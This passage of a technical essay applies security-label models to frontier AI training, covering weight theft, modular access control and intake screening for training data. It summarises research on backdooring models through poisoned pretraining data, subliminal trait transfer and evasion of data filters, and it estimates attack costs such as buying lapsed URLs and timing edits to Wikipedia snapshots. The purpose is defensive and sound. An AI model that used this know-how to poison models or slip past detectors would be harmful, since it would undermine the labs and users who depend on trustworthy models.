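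| **Serious harm if copied** | Intelligence archive: data can enter, but outgoing data needs strict checks | Frontier training cluster: data needs strict checks both ways |

The answers are rough. For instance, somebody who planted false reports in an intelligence archive could mislead a government. The archive is still in the left column because its owners can restore an altered file from a backup, if they notice the change, but can't take back a secret that a foreign agency has read. A public website belongs in the top left corner only if mistakes on it do little harm. If doctors looked up drug doses there, the site would belong with the reactor.

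The reactor's place in the top row is also only approximate. NRC puts some of a plant's security systems in Level 4 alongside the safety systems, and information about how those security systems work could help an intruder. Readings can also help a saboteur. ANSSI reports spying campaigns that collected industrial data and mapped industrial networks. In 2022, malware called Industroyer 2 attacked a Ukrainian substation using exact values specific to that site, which the attackers must have learned beforehand. This is probably why ANSSI also wants its gateways to protect the confidentiality of exported data, even though its classes don't take confidentiality into account.

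A frontier training cluster is in the bottom right corner because stolen weights and poisoned training data can both do serious harm. A single diode can block only one of them. An inward diode would stop the weights from leaving over that link but let poisoned data in, and an outward diode would do the opposite. If the lab installs both, data can again move in both directions, and each path needs its own checks.

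The cluster also depends on its data links much more than a reactor does. A power plant's fuel arrives by road or rail and its electricity leaves by cable, so its owner can disconnect the computers for three months and still sell power. A training cluster's raw material and product are both data. A disconnected cluster could continue training on text it had already loaded, but the lab could not bring in new data or deliver the finished model. An engineer can examine each patch for a reactor before anyone installs it, but trillions of words of training text are too many for anyone to read.

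ANSSI's classes cover only sabotage, and RAND's security levels cover only theft. A lab could borrow ANSSI's method and add a scale for the harm from copying, but it should keep the two scores separate. If it took the higher score, as ANSSI does with deaths and pollution, an intelligence archive and a reactor could receive the same class, and the class would not show which direction needed stricter checks.

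## What a training run does to secrecy and integrity labels

A lab that worries about both theft and tampering has to decide what secrecy and integrity labels to put on each new set of weights. The lattice rules determine these labels if training counts as an ordinary program that reads many inputs and writes one output, but the labels can be badly misleading.

### The highest secrecy label and the lowest integrity label

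Let the training program s read datasets d₁ to dₙ and write the weights w. Bell-LaPadula forbids reading up and writing down, so for every dataset

λ(dᵢ) ≤ λ(s) ≤ λ(w)

The label of the weights must therefore dominate the label of every input. The lowest label that does so is the *join*, which takes the highest level among the inputs and combines all their categories. Biba's rules reverse the inequalities:

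ω(dᵢ) ≥ ω(s) ≥ ω(w)

The integrity label of the weights can therefore be no higher than the *meet* of the inputs' integrity labels, which for simple numbered levels is the lowest number among them.

Suppose a lab has three confidentiality levels (Public, Internal and Restricted) and integrity levels from 1 to 4, and trains on five sources.

| Source | Confidentiality | Integrity | Reason for the integrity level |
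|---|---|---|---|
| Open web pages | Public | 1 | Anyone can publish a page |
| Licensed books | Internal, {books} | 3 | A known publisher edited them |
| User conversations | Internal, {users} | 1 | Customers can type anything |
| Outputs of the lab's previous model | Internal, {users} | 1 | That model learned from web pages and conversations |
| Restricted virus research | Restricted, {virology} | 4 | A trusted laboratory recorded it |
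| **Resulting weights** | **Restricted, {books, users, virology}** | **1** | |

Only people cleared for all three categories may use the model, and the lab might not employ anyone who is. The size of each source doesn't affect the labels, which would be the same whether the virus research made up half of the corpus or a single page.

If the lab dropped the virus research, the confidentiality label would fall to Internal, with the categories for books and users. Dropping the open web would not raise the integrity label, because the conversations and the older model's outputs are also at level 1. To get weights at integrity level 3, the lab would have to train on only the books and the virus research.

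Labels also pass from one model to the next when a lab trains each model partly on the outputs of the last. The confidentiality label can then only stay the same or rise, and the integrity label can only stay the same or fall. The older model's outputs are Internal because it was trained on user conversations, and the new model's outputs will be Restricted.

The low integrity label also matters in practice. Under Biba's strict policy, a program at level 3 may not read anything that a level 1 model writes. A lab whose AI agents write code for its training cluster constantly breaks this rule unless somebody checks the code and endorses it.

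### Public data, valuable weights

If the lab trained only on open web pages, the join would be Public, and Bell-LaPadula would let anybody read the weights. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues, 2023) labels weights this way, with diagrams in which public training data produces public weights. That label is right for the paper's purpose, which is to protect the people whose data went into a model, but it makes no sense for a lab that fears theft of its weights.

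Labels track information but don't account for the cost of computing. Anyone with the same pages, program and random numbers could in principle produce the same weights, but few people can pay for the computers.

A lab can fix part of this by treating its training code and settings as labeled inputs. If the code is Restricted, the weights become Restricted too. But much of the know-how is not in files. In a follow-up to its 2024 study, RAND describes it as spread across code, documents, conversations and human expertise, which makes it much harder to contain than weights. Computing power isn't information, so it has no label to pass on, and a lab that spent $100 million running a published recipe on public text would still end up with Public weights.

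A better repair is to treat the join as a minimum. The weights' label has to dominate the join, but Bell-LaPadula allows the lab to choose a higher one. The lab can set the label according to the harm that theft of the weights would do, and use the join only to check that the label is high enough.

### One restricted record

The join can also be far too high. Suppose the virus research is only one 100-word record in a corpus of ten trillion words. The weights are still Restricted, and would be even if the training program had opened the record and discarded it, because the rules depend only on what a program reads.

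This caution is reasonable because, as Wutschitz and colleagues note, large models memorise some of their training data and can produce near-identical copies. Even if a thousand prompts fail to extract the record, the next one might succeed. But the model gets the same label whether it can reproduce the record or retains no usable trace of it. If every model at a lab is Restricted for reasons like this, staff will constantly need exceptions and will probably stop taking the label seriously.

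### Aggregation

Classified networks have an older problem called aggregation, where a collection is more sensitive than any of its parts. One delivery note for a military base might show only an order for boots, while a thousand might show that a unit is about to leave for a cold region. DoD's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security*, a training sheet for US defence staff, states that unclassified information may become classified once it is aggregated. In the lattice, the join of a thousand Unclassified labels is still Unclassified, so a person has to notice the added sensitivity and raise the label by hand.

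A language model makes aggregation easier because it has been trained on the whole collection and can combine pieces on request. Lugo, an official at the Pentagon's AI office, told DefenseScoop (2024) that scattered operational details could add up to something sensitive, and that his office was drafting a classification guide for language models. He also doubted whether anyone could trust that a model's apparent secrets were real. In one commentator's thought experiment, published on a Canisius University blog, a Top Secret model checks the answers of a Secret model. If it flags an answer as Top Secret, the Secret model becomes Top Secret too, and staff must take it offline and start wiping machines. This is not any agency's policy, but it follows from the rule that a container needs a label as high as its contents.

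Valuable weights trained on public text resemble a case of aggregation because they also deserve a higher label than their inputs, though for a slightly different reason. The delivery notes are sensitive because of what a reader can infer from them, whereas a thief would want the weights even if they revealed no new fact about the world.

### Noninterference

File labels don't show whether a record shaped the model or made no difference. *Noninterference*, a property Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982, can in principle make that distinction. It requires that what people at a low level see be exactly the same whatever secrets exist at a higher level.

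Wutschitz and colleagues adapt it to machine learning. Let D be the whole dataset, U a group of users, and D_U the part of D that every user in the group may read. The system f takes a question x and produces an answer, possibly with some randomness. It satisfies noninterference if, for any two datasets D and D′ and any set of answers S,

D_U = D′_U implies Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S]

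If somebody replaced every document that these users may not read and trained the system again, the probability of each answer would not change. A larger group gets access to less. If Alice and Bob write a report together, for example, the assistant may draw only on documents that both of them can read.

Noninterference requires that what a user sees stay the same when the inputs that user may not read are replaced. A single model trained on all the data will almost always fail this test, because each record changes the weights slightly. Wutschitz and colleagues therefore treat giving more people access to such a model as declassification. But noninterference does not protect valuable weights trained on public data, because when everyone may read every input, there is nothing to replace and the system passes automatically.

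The same property can protect integrity. Wutschitz and colleagues suggest that users could specify that only data with good enough integrity labels may affect their answers. An attacker could then replace every untrusted page without changing those answers, so planting a page would achieve nothing. But for a model trained on the open web, this would remove the influence of most of its training data.

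### Training on shared data and looking up the rest

The simplest way to achieve noninterference is to train only on data that every user may see, but this produces a worse model. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference using GPT-2, an early language model, and comments from 50 Reddit forums, each treated as if it were open only to certain users. The measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The model trained only on public data averaged 55.5, and one trained further on all 50 forums averaged 29.8.

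A lab could instead train a separate model for every combination of permissions, but 50 forums would require 2⁵⁰ models, more than a quadrillion.

Wutschitz and colleagues prefer *retrieval*. The model trains on public data, and when a user asks a question, the system looks up relevant documents that the user is allowed to read and adds them to the prompt. Restricted documents never affect the weights. If somebody loses access to a document, the operator changes its label without retraining the model.

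In a test of this approach, GPT-3 predicted the abstracts of scientific papers, with each paper's authors as the permitted users. Given the first tenth of an abstract, the public model had a perplexity of 10.9 on papers from the publisher Elsevier. Letting it look up the authors' other papers reduced the perplexity to 9.71. On a second collection, perplexity fell from 12.6 to 10.6. In a smaller test on 50 Elsevier abstracts, retrieval did about as well as training a personal model for each group of authors, with perplexities of 8.42 and 8.50.

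Defence users are moving toward the same approach. GovCon Wire reports that the US Air Force was advised to keep one searchable index and filter results by the user's attributes, because separate stores for each classification lose context. The filter has to be strict, or the system may fetch a document the user isn't cleared to see.

Retrieval works well for facts in particular documents. It probably won't be enough for a lab that wants to use restricted data to make its model better at biology. Tiwari and colleagues argue that training is likely to be more effective for learning from large amounts of data or merging knowledge from several fields, and that long prompts take a lot of computation.

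### Separate modules for separate labels

Tiwari and colleagues confine restricted training data to separate parts of the model. They start with a public model and train a small add-on module, called an expert, on each group of restricted documents. When a user asks a question, the system picks a few relevant experts from those the user may access and blends their outputs. Each expert's label is the join of the public label and the labels of its own documents, so a restricted document can raise the label of its expert without raising the label of the whole model.

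The component that chooses the experts can also leak information. If it were trained on all the data, documents the user is not allowed to read could influence which of the permitted experts answer. Tiwari and colleagues therefore choose experts by comparing the question only with summaries of documents the user is allowed to read.

With all 50 forums accessible, this arrangement reduced perplexity by 38% compared with the public model. Ordinary training on everything, which offers no protection, reduced it by 48%. With one accessible forum, the average reduction was only 11.5%. On computer code, the reductions with full access were 44% to 62%, compared with about 75% for unprotected training. The extra delay was at most 1.9% and the extra memory on each processor at most 13%, but those figures assume that three experts run in parallel on three graphics processors. Merging the experts into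 one avoids this overhead, but it shrank the improvement on the forums from 38% to 29%.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) later tried the idea on much larger models. Organisations train experts on their own private data without showing it to one another. They all start from the same frozen public model, which keeps the experts compatible when combined. The largest version has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active at once, and the experts improved on the public model by an average of 41% across 31 tasks. An owner can withdraw its data by removing its expert. However, the private datasets were mostly simulated from public text, and an expert's weights may still reveal something about its training data. Shi and colleagues leave it to each owner to add further protection.

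*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, 2026) focuses on proving which modules ran. The system checks a trusted record of the user's permissions before it chooses any experts, and nothing in the prompt can change the result. In 96 test events where the user lacked permission, or the record was missing or malformed, no private expert ran. Huang and Singh also put a similar gate on an ordinary add-on adapter, which still ran 1,225 times when it should have been off. The private experts raised one tool-use score by 21 percentage points and left another almost unchanged. Huang and Singh caution that the public model can still have much the same ability when a private expert stays off.

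Stronger separation would need to begin in pretraining, when a model acquires most of its knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a shared core together with removable modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. In a test with five versions of a model, one training run replaced five, and the results stayed close to those of separately trained models at sizes up to 5 billion parameters. The method also copes with missing labels, which any real corpus will have. When half the data had no label, removing a module left the model about as good at the removed subject as it would have been after 60% of normal training, compared with 85% for a model trained without the labelled examples of that subject.

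This system doesn't satisfy noninterference, though. In the experiment with virology data, batches of restricted text always updated their own module, and about half the time they also updated the shared core. Under the join rule, the core would therefore take the highest label of all. Roland and colleagues measure how much ability remains after they remove a module, and how easily a little extra training brings it back. These measurements can help support a decision to lower the label, but they cannot prove that the core contains no secrets.

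Applying several restrictions at once causes another problem. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) gives each user a set of switches that reduce parts of one model, so that the possible settings form a lattice. Combining two users' restrictions mostly kept the dangerous abilities suppressed. But settings that were harmless separately could damage the model's ordinary abilities when combined, and the paper proves that no general limit on this damage exists. On test questions that were not used to find the settings, the suppression also fell by half or more, and for cybersecurity it disappeared.

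All of these methods physically limit which parameters can run, which is stronger protection than asking a fully trained model to respect permissions. According to *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), models may seem to respect access rules and then fail on real data or detailed policies. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible improvement, based on the finding that a model's internal states for the same question fall into separate regions under different permissions. Even if that made refusals reliable, one set of weights would still have been trained on all the data, and a thief could remove the controls.

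Modules also do much less for integrity than for secrecy. Every expert depends on the shared model, so an expert's integrity label can be no higher than the shared model's. If the shared model was trained on the open web, it is at level 1, and so is an expert trained on the virus laboratory's level 4 data. Keeping bad data inside one expert is still worthwhile, because the lab can switch that expert off, but poisoned data in the shared model affects every user.

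### Differential privacy

Modules keep restricted data away from some users. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one person's data can affect a model that everyone uses. In the usual method, the training program caps each contribution and adds random noise. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ only in the data of one user. A training method f is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes S,

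Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits the factor by which one user's data can change the probability of any outcome. Delta (δ) is a small probability added to that limit. Suppose that training without Anna's data has a one in a million chance of producing a model that prints her address. With her data and ε = 1, the chance is at most 2.7 in a million, plus δ. With ε = 8, it could be as high as 3 in a thousand, plus δ. If ε and δ are both zero, her data can't affect the result. Wutschitz and colleagues note that this is equivalent to noninterference, provided users can access their own data, but it would make training on private data pointless.

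One approach is to treat differentially private training as declassification. If the operator decides that the privacy parameter ε is small enough, the weights may have a lower secrecy label than the data. However, there is no agreement on what value is safe. In theory, only values up to about 1 give meaningful protection, though in practice values up to 10 have stopped some known attacks.

This protection works quite well for a single stray record but badly for a restricted dataset, because it weakens when many records contain the same secret. For a group of k users or records, ε becomes roughly k times as large. The smallest Reddit forums in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment had about 3,000 comments, so a very strict ε of 0.01 for each comment would become 30 for the forum. At that value, the bound allows the probability to grow by a factor of about ten trillion, which is no protection.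 Deleting duplicates helps, but it can miss records that express the same secret in different words.

Private training also makes models worse. Tiwari and colleagues cite accuracy losses between 1% and 40% for GPT-2 at ε = 8, even when the training protects only single examples. The GPT-3 service that Wutschitz and colleagues used didn't offer private training, so they used ordinary training on all the papers as a best case. It improved perplexity by only about 2.5% on one collection and made it worse on the other, so private training, which adds noise, could hardly have been attractive there. Updates are also difficult because every new model trained on the same people's data uses up more of the allowed ε.

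The inequality limits harmful influence as well as leaks, so one planted web page could do little to a model trained this way. But an attacker who can plant one page can usually plant hundreds, and each additional page weakens the protection.

### Lipner's rules for software development

Lipner's *Non-Discretionary Controls for Commercial Applications* (1982) is the closest precedent for using both secrecy and integrity labels on something like a training run. It considers a company whose programmers write software that other employees run on live business data. The programmers shouldn't have access to the live data, the employees who run the programs shouldn't change them, and a new program should reach the live system only through a controlled and audited step.

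Lipner used military-style labels with categories such as *development* and *production*. A programmer could read and change code under development, but had no access to production code or data. An ordinary employee could run production programs and change production data, but couldn't change the programs themselves. Lipner first tried this with Bell-LaPadula labels alone and then added Biba's, which made the rules simpler and protected the system's own programs better. The system controller role had the special privilege of moving a program from development to production.

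AI training fits this plan fairly well. Newly collected data belongs in development, and data approved for training belongs in production. Engineers who write collection scripts shouldn't be able to add pages to the approved corpus themselves. Compiling a program is rather like training, because a compiler reads many source files and writes one output that takes labels from all of them.

However, Lipner's controller could have someone read a program's changed lines and test the program before approving it. A training corpus is too large to check that way, and even a careful reader could not predict what a model would learn from it. Lipner's plan shows a lab where to put the approval step and whom to keep away from it, but the lab still needs a way to decide what to approve.

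### Which labels to build first

Lipner's combination of secrecy and integrity labels is still unusual. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) adds security controls to OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI assistant, for hospitals, banks and defence contractors. It gives each piece of data a level, a set of compartments (categories, in Bell-LaPadula terms) and limits on who may receive it. When two pieces are combined, the result gets the join of their labels. Metere compared several theories and chose Bell-LaPadula as the main one. He left Biba's integrity labels as "complementary, future work" because the organisations he had in mind fear disclosure most.

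That is a reasonable choice for an assistant that handles medical records. Metere also protects integrity in other ways, such as signatures on software modules and a buffer that can undo the assistant's actions. But malicious instructions hidden in a document are an integrity problem too. Metere lists them among the known threats to AI assistants, and his filter for them is a thin layer of keyword and pattern matching.

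Labs should probably assign integrity labels to training data before they assign confidentiality labels. Every page on the open web has the same confidentiality label, so a lab can't use Bell-LaPadula labels to decide which pages to worry about. Integrity labels might help if they recorded where each page came from and who could have changed it. They are also hard to add later, because once a lab has cleaned, merged and shuffled its data, it may no longer know the source of each passage. If it finds poisoned data after training, it may have to train again. A confidentiality label for the finished weights takes one decision, which the lab can make before training starts. Labeling the data first isn't a reason to delay protecting the weights.

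### Models trained on classified data

The US government has published rules for using classified information with AI, but they don't cover how to label the weights of a model trained on it. The rules are in a March 30 notice from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026), which sets American standards for classification markings. The notice forbids staff to enter classified information into AI systems connected to the internet or to any environment not accredited for such information. It also advises agencies to involve their security, classification and technology staff in deciding what each system may handle.

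ISOO also describes "one-way open" systems, which take in outside material such as public web data but don't pass on what users tell them. Classified networks usually follow the same pattern, with easy entry and restricted exit. The notice presents one-way open systems as a way to protect users' information and doesn't discuss whether the incoming data might be malicious.

NSA's advice comes closer to a labelling rule. According to *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, NSA recommends classifying an AI system's inputs and outputs at the same level. If weights count as the output of training, this resembles the join rule when all the data has one label. The recommendation is less clear for data with mixed labels, and it doesn't address categories.

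The gap may soon matter. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes an MIT Technology Review report that the Pentagon plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data in accredited data centres. The Pentagon intends to test the training on unclassified data first. Until now, according to The Decoder, models could read classified data but not learn from it, which is essentially the retrieval approach.

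In Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Aalok Mehta, a former policy leader at Google and OpenAI, described the main risk as people getting information they may not be cleared to see if the whole department shares one model. The join rule would prevent this by limiting the model to people cleared for everything in its training data, but then most of the department couldn't use it.

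## Bringing training data in

A lab that trains on the open web has to move low-integrity data into one of its most trusted networks. Biba's strict policy forbids this until somebody endorses the data, which means checking it and authorising a higher integrity label. The lab's intake procedure has to provide the evidence for that decision. The *SL5 Standard*, by Thiergart and colleagues, puts the staging area for outside data physically apart from the lab's internal systems and sends anything that fails automated screening into quarantine.

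### What endorsement requires

In the earlier example, open web pages had integrity level 1 and licensed books had level 3. Endorsing a web page at level 3 means trusting text that anyone could have written as much as text from a known publisher, so someone should be able to justify the endorsement.

A check supports endorsement only if poisoned data is less likely to pass it than clean data. In terms of odds:

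odds of poison after passing = odds before × P(pass | poisoned) / P(pass | clean)

If a check passes 90% of clean documents and 9% of poisoned ones, the odds that a document is poisoned fall to a tenth of what they were once it passes. A document should keep the label it had if the check passes clean and poisoned documents at the same rate, however expensive the check was.

### Malicious files and malicious text

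Some malicious data attacks the computer that opens it. In December 2022, attackers got a malicious package into the software that PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, depends on. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, cites this case and reports a significant increase in malicious models on sharing sites such as Hugging Face.

The classified procedures for low-to-high transfers were built for this threat, and they work unusually well for training text. Before training, a program called a tokeniser turns the text into a list of whole numbers, one for each token. If the vocabulary has 200,000 entries, a small checker can confirm that every number lies between 0 and 199,999 and that the file contains nothing else, including macros or embedded objects. The tokeniser has to open the dangerous originals, so it belongs on the staging side, like the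 converter that opened the analyst's radar manual. Software, and any coding tasks that the lab will run during training, can't be reduced to a list of numbers, so they need full scanning.

The checker would accept a poisoned sentence as readily as any other, because malicious text attacks the model rather than the computer and can be grammatical, correctly formatted and free of executable code. Thiergart and colleagues nevertheless class it as malicious code, so that the usual duties of updating detectors, raising alerts and handling false alarms apply. That is sensible administratively, but detecting malicious text is unlike detecting malware. An analyst can run a suspected virus on an isolated machine and watch what it does, whereas a poisoned document may do nothing unless the model also trains on a few hundred others like it.

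### How much poison is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They were trying to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish only when its input contained a particular trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

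If the number of documents an attacker needs stays constant as training sets grow, larger sets are more exposed, because they offer more places to plant those documents. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger sets safer. In a corpus of 36 trillion tokens, 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about one in 86 million. Applying the finding to a corpus that large extrapolates far beyond the sizes that Souly and colleagues tested, and gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. But they saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

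These results cast doubt on a suggestion from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with the NSA and other agencies, to add clean data to outnumber poisoned examples when there are few of them. In these experiments, mixing clean data in with the poison did not help, but further training on clean data afterwards slowly weakened a backdoor. This might be a reason to put the most trusted data last.

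Dilution does work against cruder attacks. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text when a share ε of their training data was corrupted. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

where C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. If training responded smoothly to poison, a would generally be 2, and a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare examples having an outsized influence on training. In either case the damage depends on the share of poison, so making a model worse at everything takes far more planted text than giving it one hidden behaviour. The lab would also be more likely to notice.

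Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested something Souly and colleagues did not, which is whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%. The attack still sometimes worked when only 0.0005% of the data (500,000 tokens) was poisoned,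 which is close to the amount that Souly and colleagues needed.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested a milder poison, text that favoured one company over a rival, and its effect faded in post-training. After pretraining, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test pairs, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, a form of post-training, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models kept less of the bias than smaller ones, so model size had opposite effects in the two studies. Perhaps post-training weakens a general bias because it consists of ordinary questions, but leaves a backdoor intact because those questions almost never include the trigger. This is a guess, and the two studies also used different training recipes.

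### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A backdoor document has to mention the trigger, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data that does not mention it. They called this subliminal learning. For example, they told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

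Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open models, with 10,000 number lists in each dataset. In one case, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only when the test began with the same standing instruction the student had seen in training. Without any instruction, the share was 12.9%. The effect also depended on LoRA, a method that saves computing by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. It was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

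The accidental version is therefore probably a minor concern for large training runs that update every weight. A deliberate version may be harder to dismiss. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea into a poisoning attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example.

Labs train on a great deal of text that their own models wrote. If a model can pass on a trait through lists of numbers, nobody can justify a higher label for such text by reading it. Endorsement has to rest on evidence about the model that wrote the text, including what that model was trained on and what instructions it had.

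### Collection

When a lab collects data, it can learn where the data came from and who could have changed it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping these facts, known as provenance, in a signed database that allows additions but no undetected changes. It also recommends signing each dataset on arrival and checking it against a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a file's exact contents.

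A publisher's signature on a licensed encyclopedia shows that the text is exactly what the publisher released. If the lab trusts the publisher's editors, the signature supports level 3. It can't show that the editors were right, or that nobody had broken into the publisher's systems before it signed the text.

Hashes are useful for datasets that are lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses lapse, and whoever buys them can change what the lab will download. The agencies estimate that buying enough addresses to poison a dataset would cost around $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 in one. If the curator recorded a hash for each item, the lab can discard anything that has changed.

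An ordinary web crawl has no trusted original to compare with, and web pages change constantly for good reasons. The agencies suggest accepting an item only if it appears on many different sites, which makes attacks harder but also excludes knowledge that few people have written down. They advise organisations that can't vet crawled data properly not to use it until better infrastructure exists, but a frontier lab is unlikely to follow that advice.

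A lab can track provenance more finely than by website. Graf and colleagues checked 181,857 crawled pages and detected comment sections on 3.4% of them. On such a page, a known journalist may have written the article and anonymous visitors the comments, but the lab's software extracts both as one text. Under the meet rule, the whole text then takes the visitors' level. Graf and colleagues suggest handling comments separately, so that a lab could delete them or filter them more strictly. The article could then keep its own label. The lab has to separate the two at collection, because converting the page to plain text removes the boundary between them.

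### Staging

Isolation keeps unchecked data away from the training network and lets the lab make sure that the copy it checks is the copy it later admits, but it doesn't make the data more trustworthy. Guo and Tomlinson describe the machines that bring outside data into an AI data centre as gateways whose monitoring and logging are essential.

Waiting can add some evidence that data is clean if somebody is correcting the source in the meantime. Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, and an attacker can edit pages just before one, too late for volunteers to undo the damage. The agencies cite an estimate that this could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. They suggest freezing edits before a snapshot long enough for editors to review them. A lab can get a similar benefit by collecting a page twice, some weeks apart, and treating newly added visitor content as riskier, as Graf and colleagues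 propose. On a neglected blog, though, nobody removes a planted comment, so a month's delay doesn't show that the page is clean. Live sources that a model queries during training cannot be held in staging.

### Automated screening

Labs already filter web data heavily, mainly to remove spam, foreign-language pages and bad writing. Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text would get through. They simulated comments on real crawled pages, without posting anything, and ran the pages through the filters of an open training dataset called Dolma 3. The chance that a planted comment reaches the final corpus is the chance that a page accepts comments, times the chance that the comment survives text extraction, times the chance that the page passes the filters:

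0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is about one attempt in 750. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, which automated posting could do. Spam protection that the simulation didn't capture might lower the success rate, and other labs' filters may be stricter.

The filters remove 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but they also remove 92.8% of the pages with ordinary comments. The ratio in the odds formula is 5.5/7.2, or about 0.76, so passing the filters lowers the odds that a page is poisoned by only about a quarter. Graf and colleagues do not consider even that difference significant. The filters reduce the amount of poison mostly by discarding pages of both kinds, so passing them is hardly a reason to raise a label.

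Deduplication removes repeated passages, so it can show that no text appears in the corpus hundreds of times word for word. It had no effect on the planted comments in the simulation. It would probably also have missed much of the poison that Hu and colleagues used, because they wrote it in many styles on many topics. Some labs have a model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed the cruder kinds of poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

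The *SL5 Standard* therefore calls for detectors for adversarial content in text, images, code and every other kind of data a model might take in, with stricter thresholds for training data. Thiergart and colleagues write that robust detection "remains an open research problem", and they list its feasibility among the standard's main open questions. Measured success rates can also mislead, because a detector that catches 99% of known attacks may catch far fewer from an attacker who has a copy of it and rewrites each document until it passes.

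### Human review

Suppose the corpus has 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 1.8 billion hours to read them. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 900,000 years for one reader, or 90 years for ten thousand.

The introduction to the *SL5 Standard* calls for external data to be held until it has been through both automated detection and human review. But the detailed controls only require people to review the data that the detectors quarantine, or a sample of it, and the lab sets the amount according to its capacity and the number of false alarms. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the corpus has 36 billion of them. If the detectors quarantine one in a thousand, that leaves 36 million to review, and reading them all would take 900 working years. A rich company could just about pay for that, but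 even if all 250 poisoned documents were in quarantine, reviewers would find only one in every 144,000 documents they read. Reviewing quarantined data mainly shows how often the alarms are false. It provides no evidence about the documents that the detectors passed, which are the ones the lab trains on.

A random sample of the admitted data would fill part of that gap. One person would need about 25 working years to read a million documents. If none of them is poisoned, the lab can be 95% confident that fewer than three documents in a million are, but in a corpus of this size that still allows about 108,000 poisoned documents. If the corpus contained 250 poisoned documents, the chance that the sample included any of them would be 0.7%. Sampling works well for detecting a source that is bad throughout, but it is nearly useless against a small, careful attack. It works better on post-training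 data, because a sample of 1,000 documents is a tenth of a set of 10,000.

All of this assumes that readers would recognise poisoned data. The agencies warn that some edits look valid to people but still affect a machine, and the lists in the subliminal learning experiments looked like ordinary number lists.

Language models can read much faster. At RAND's 2024 figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, a model could read the whole corpus for $180 million, and a small model would cost far less. This solves the problem of volume, but the model was probably trained on the open web itself, so Biba's rules would not let it raise labels. Thiergart and colleagues also warn about inputs written to compromise the models that review code. A model could still help by picking out documents for people to read, a task in which its mistakes would matter less.

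### Admission

Somebody then has to assign each source an integrity level. Level 3 is defensible for the encyclopedia, which has a signature and known editors. None of the steps so far supports much more than level 1 for the crawled pages. If the lab trains on them anyway, as it almost certainly will, it should record an exception to the integrity rules rather than raise the label, because an inflated label would mislead whoever later decides how far to trust the model's code.

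After approval, the lab signs the dataset and checks the signature when training begins. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises aborting the run if the check fails. This guards against tampering after approval, including by the lab's own staff.

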